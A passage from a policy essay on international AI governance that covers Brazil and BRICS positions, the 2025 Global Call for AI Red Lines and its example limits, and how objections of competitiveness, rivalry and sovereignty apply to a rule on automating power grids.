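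Brazil is more open to regulation. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would require human supervision of high-risk AI, including some systems used as safety devices in electricity and water networks. Like the EU's AI Act, the bill would allow automation under supervision. Brazil also supports binding rules on autonomous weapons.

Both countries belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes China and Russia. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance, and for that governance to respect national sovereignty and the needs of developing countries. They would probably want help with training and equipment in return for accepting any costly duty.

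### The 2025 call for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is stricter than any of these proposals. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates, AI researchers and former heads of state.

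The call left governments to choose the limits, but its organisers suggested examples. One would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. This would protect a power grid from outside AI agents but would not restrict the AI that the grid company uses. Another would ban leaving nuclear launch decisions to AI.

A third example, more relevant to automation, would prohibit AI systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of them. Like the stop button in version B of the grid case, this prohibition would achieve little without a duty to keep the electricity flowing after a shutdown.

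Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. The main proposals still under discussion in early December 2026 had later dates. Britain hopes to agree its compact in 2027, and the talks on autonomous weapons may last until 2028. Neither is certain to produce binding rules. Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, two days after the call's launch, had already made an enforceable agreement that included the United States unlikely.

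### How the objections apply to power grids

Governments that favour international rules mainly cite safety and public trust. Burnham says the public must be confident that AI is a force for good. A rule on power grids would serve this aim in a way voters could understand. Opposing governments mainly cite competitiveness, sovereignty and the behaviour of rivals, but these objections concern AI in general and do not all apply equally to a control room.

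Competitiveness is a weak objection to a narrow rule on rationing or staffing. Keeping two engineers on duty around the clock would not slow the training of AI models and would add very little to the cost of a national grid. Governments would have a stronger case against a requirement to keep enough staff and equipment to run the whole network without AI for two weeks, because that could cost far more, especially once the network had become too complex to manage by hand.

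Distrust of rivals is also less of an obstacle to this rule than to limits on AI development. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. By contrast, a country that secretly automated its control rooms would save some wages but gain little power over others. Other countries could keep their engineers without falling behind, so a government could adopt the rule at home without waiting for its rivals. For the same reason, it may see little need for a treaty.

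Sovereignty is the hardest objection to answer. Governments treat electricity as a matter of national security, and an inspector who learned how engineers restart a network would also learn how to keep it switched off. A treaty could let each country appoint its own inspectors and share only the results, if other governments were willing to trust those results.

Chatham House (2026) argued in March that the present economics and politics of AI make co-ordination "close to impossible", and that governments should prepare to act after a crisis. Supporters of a limit on grid automation could follow this advice by drafting a rule now and proposing it after a serious blackout.
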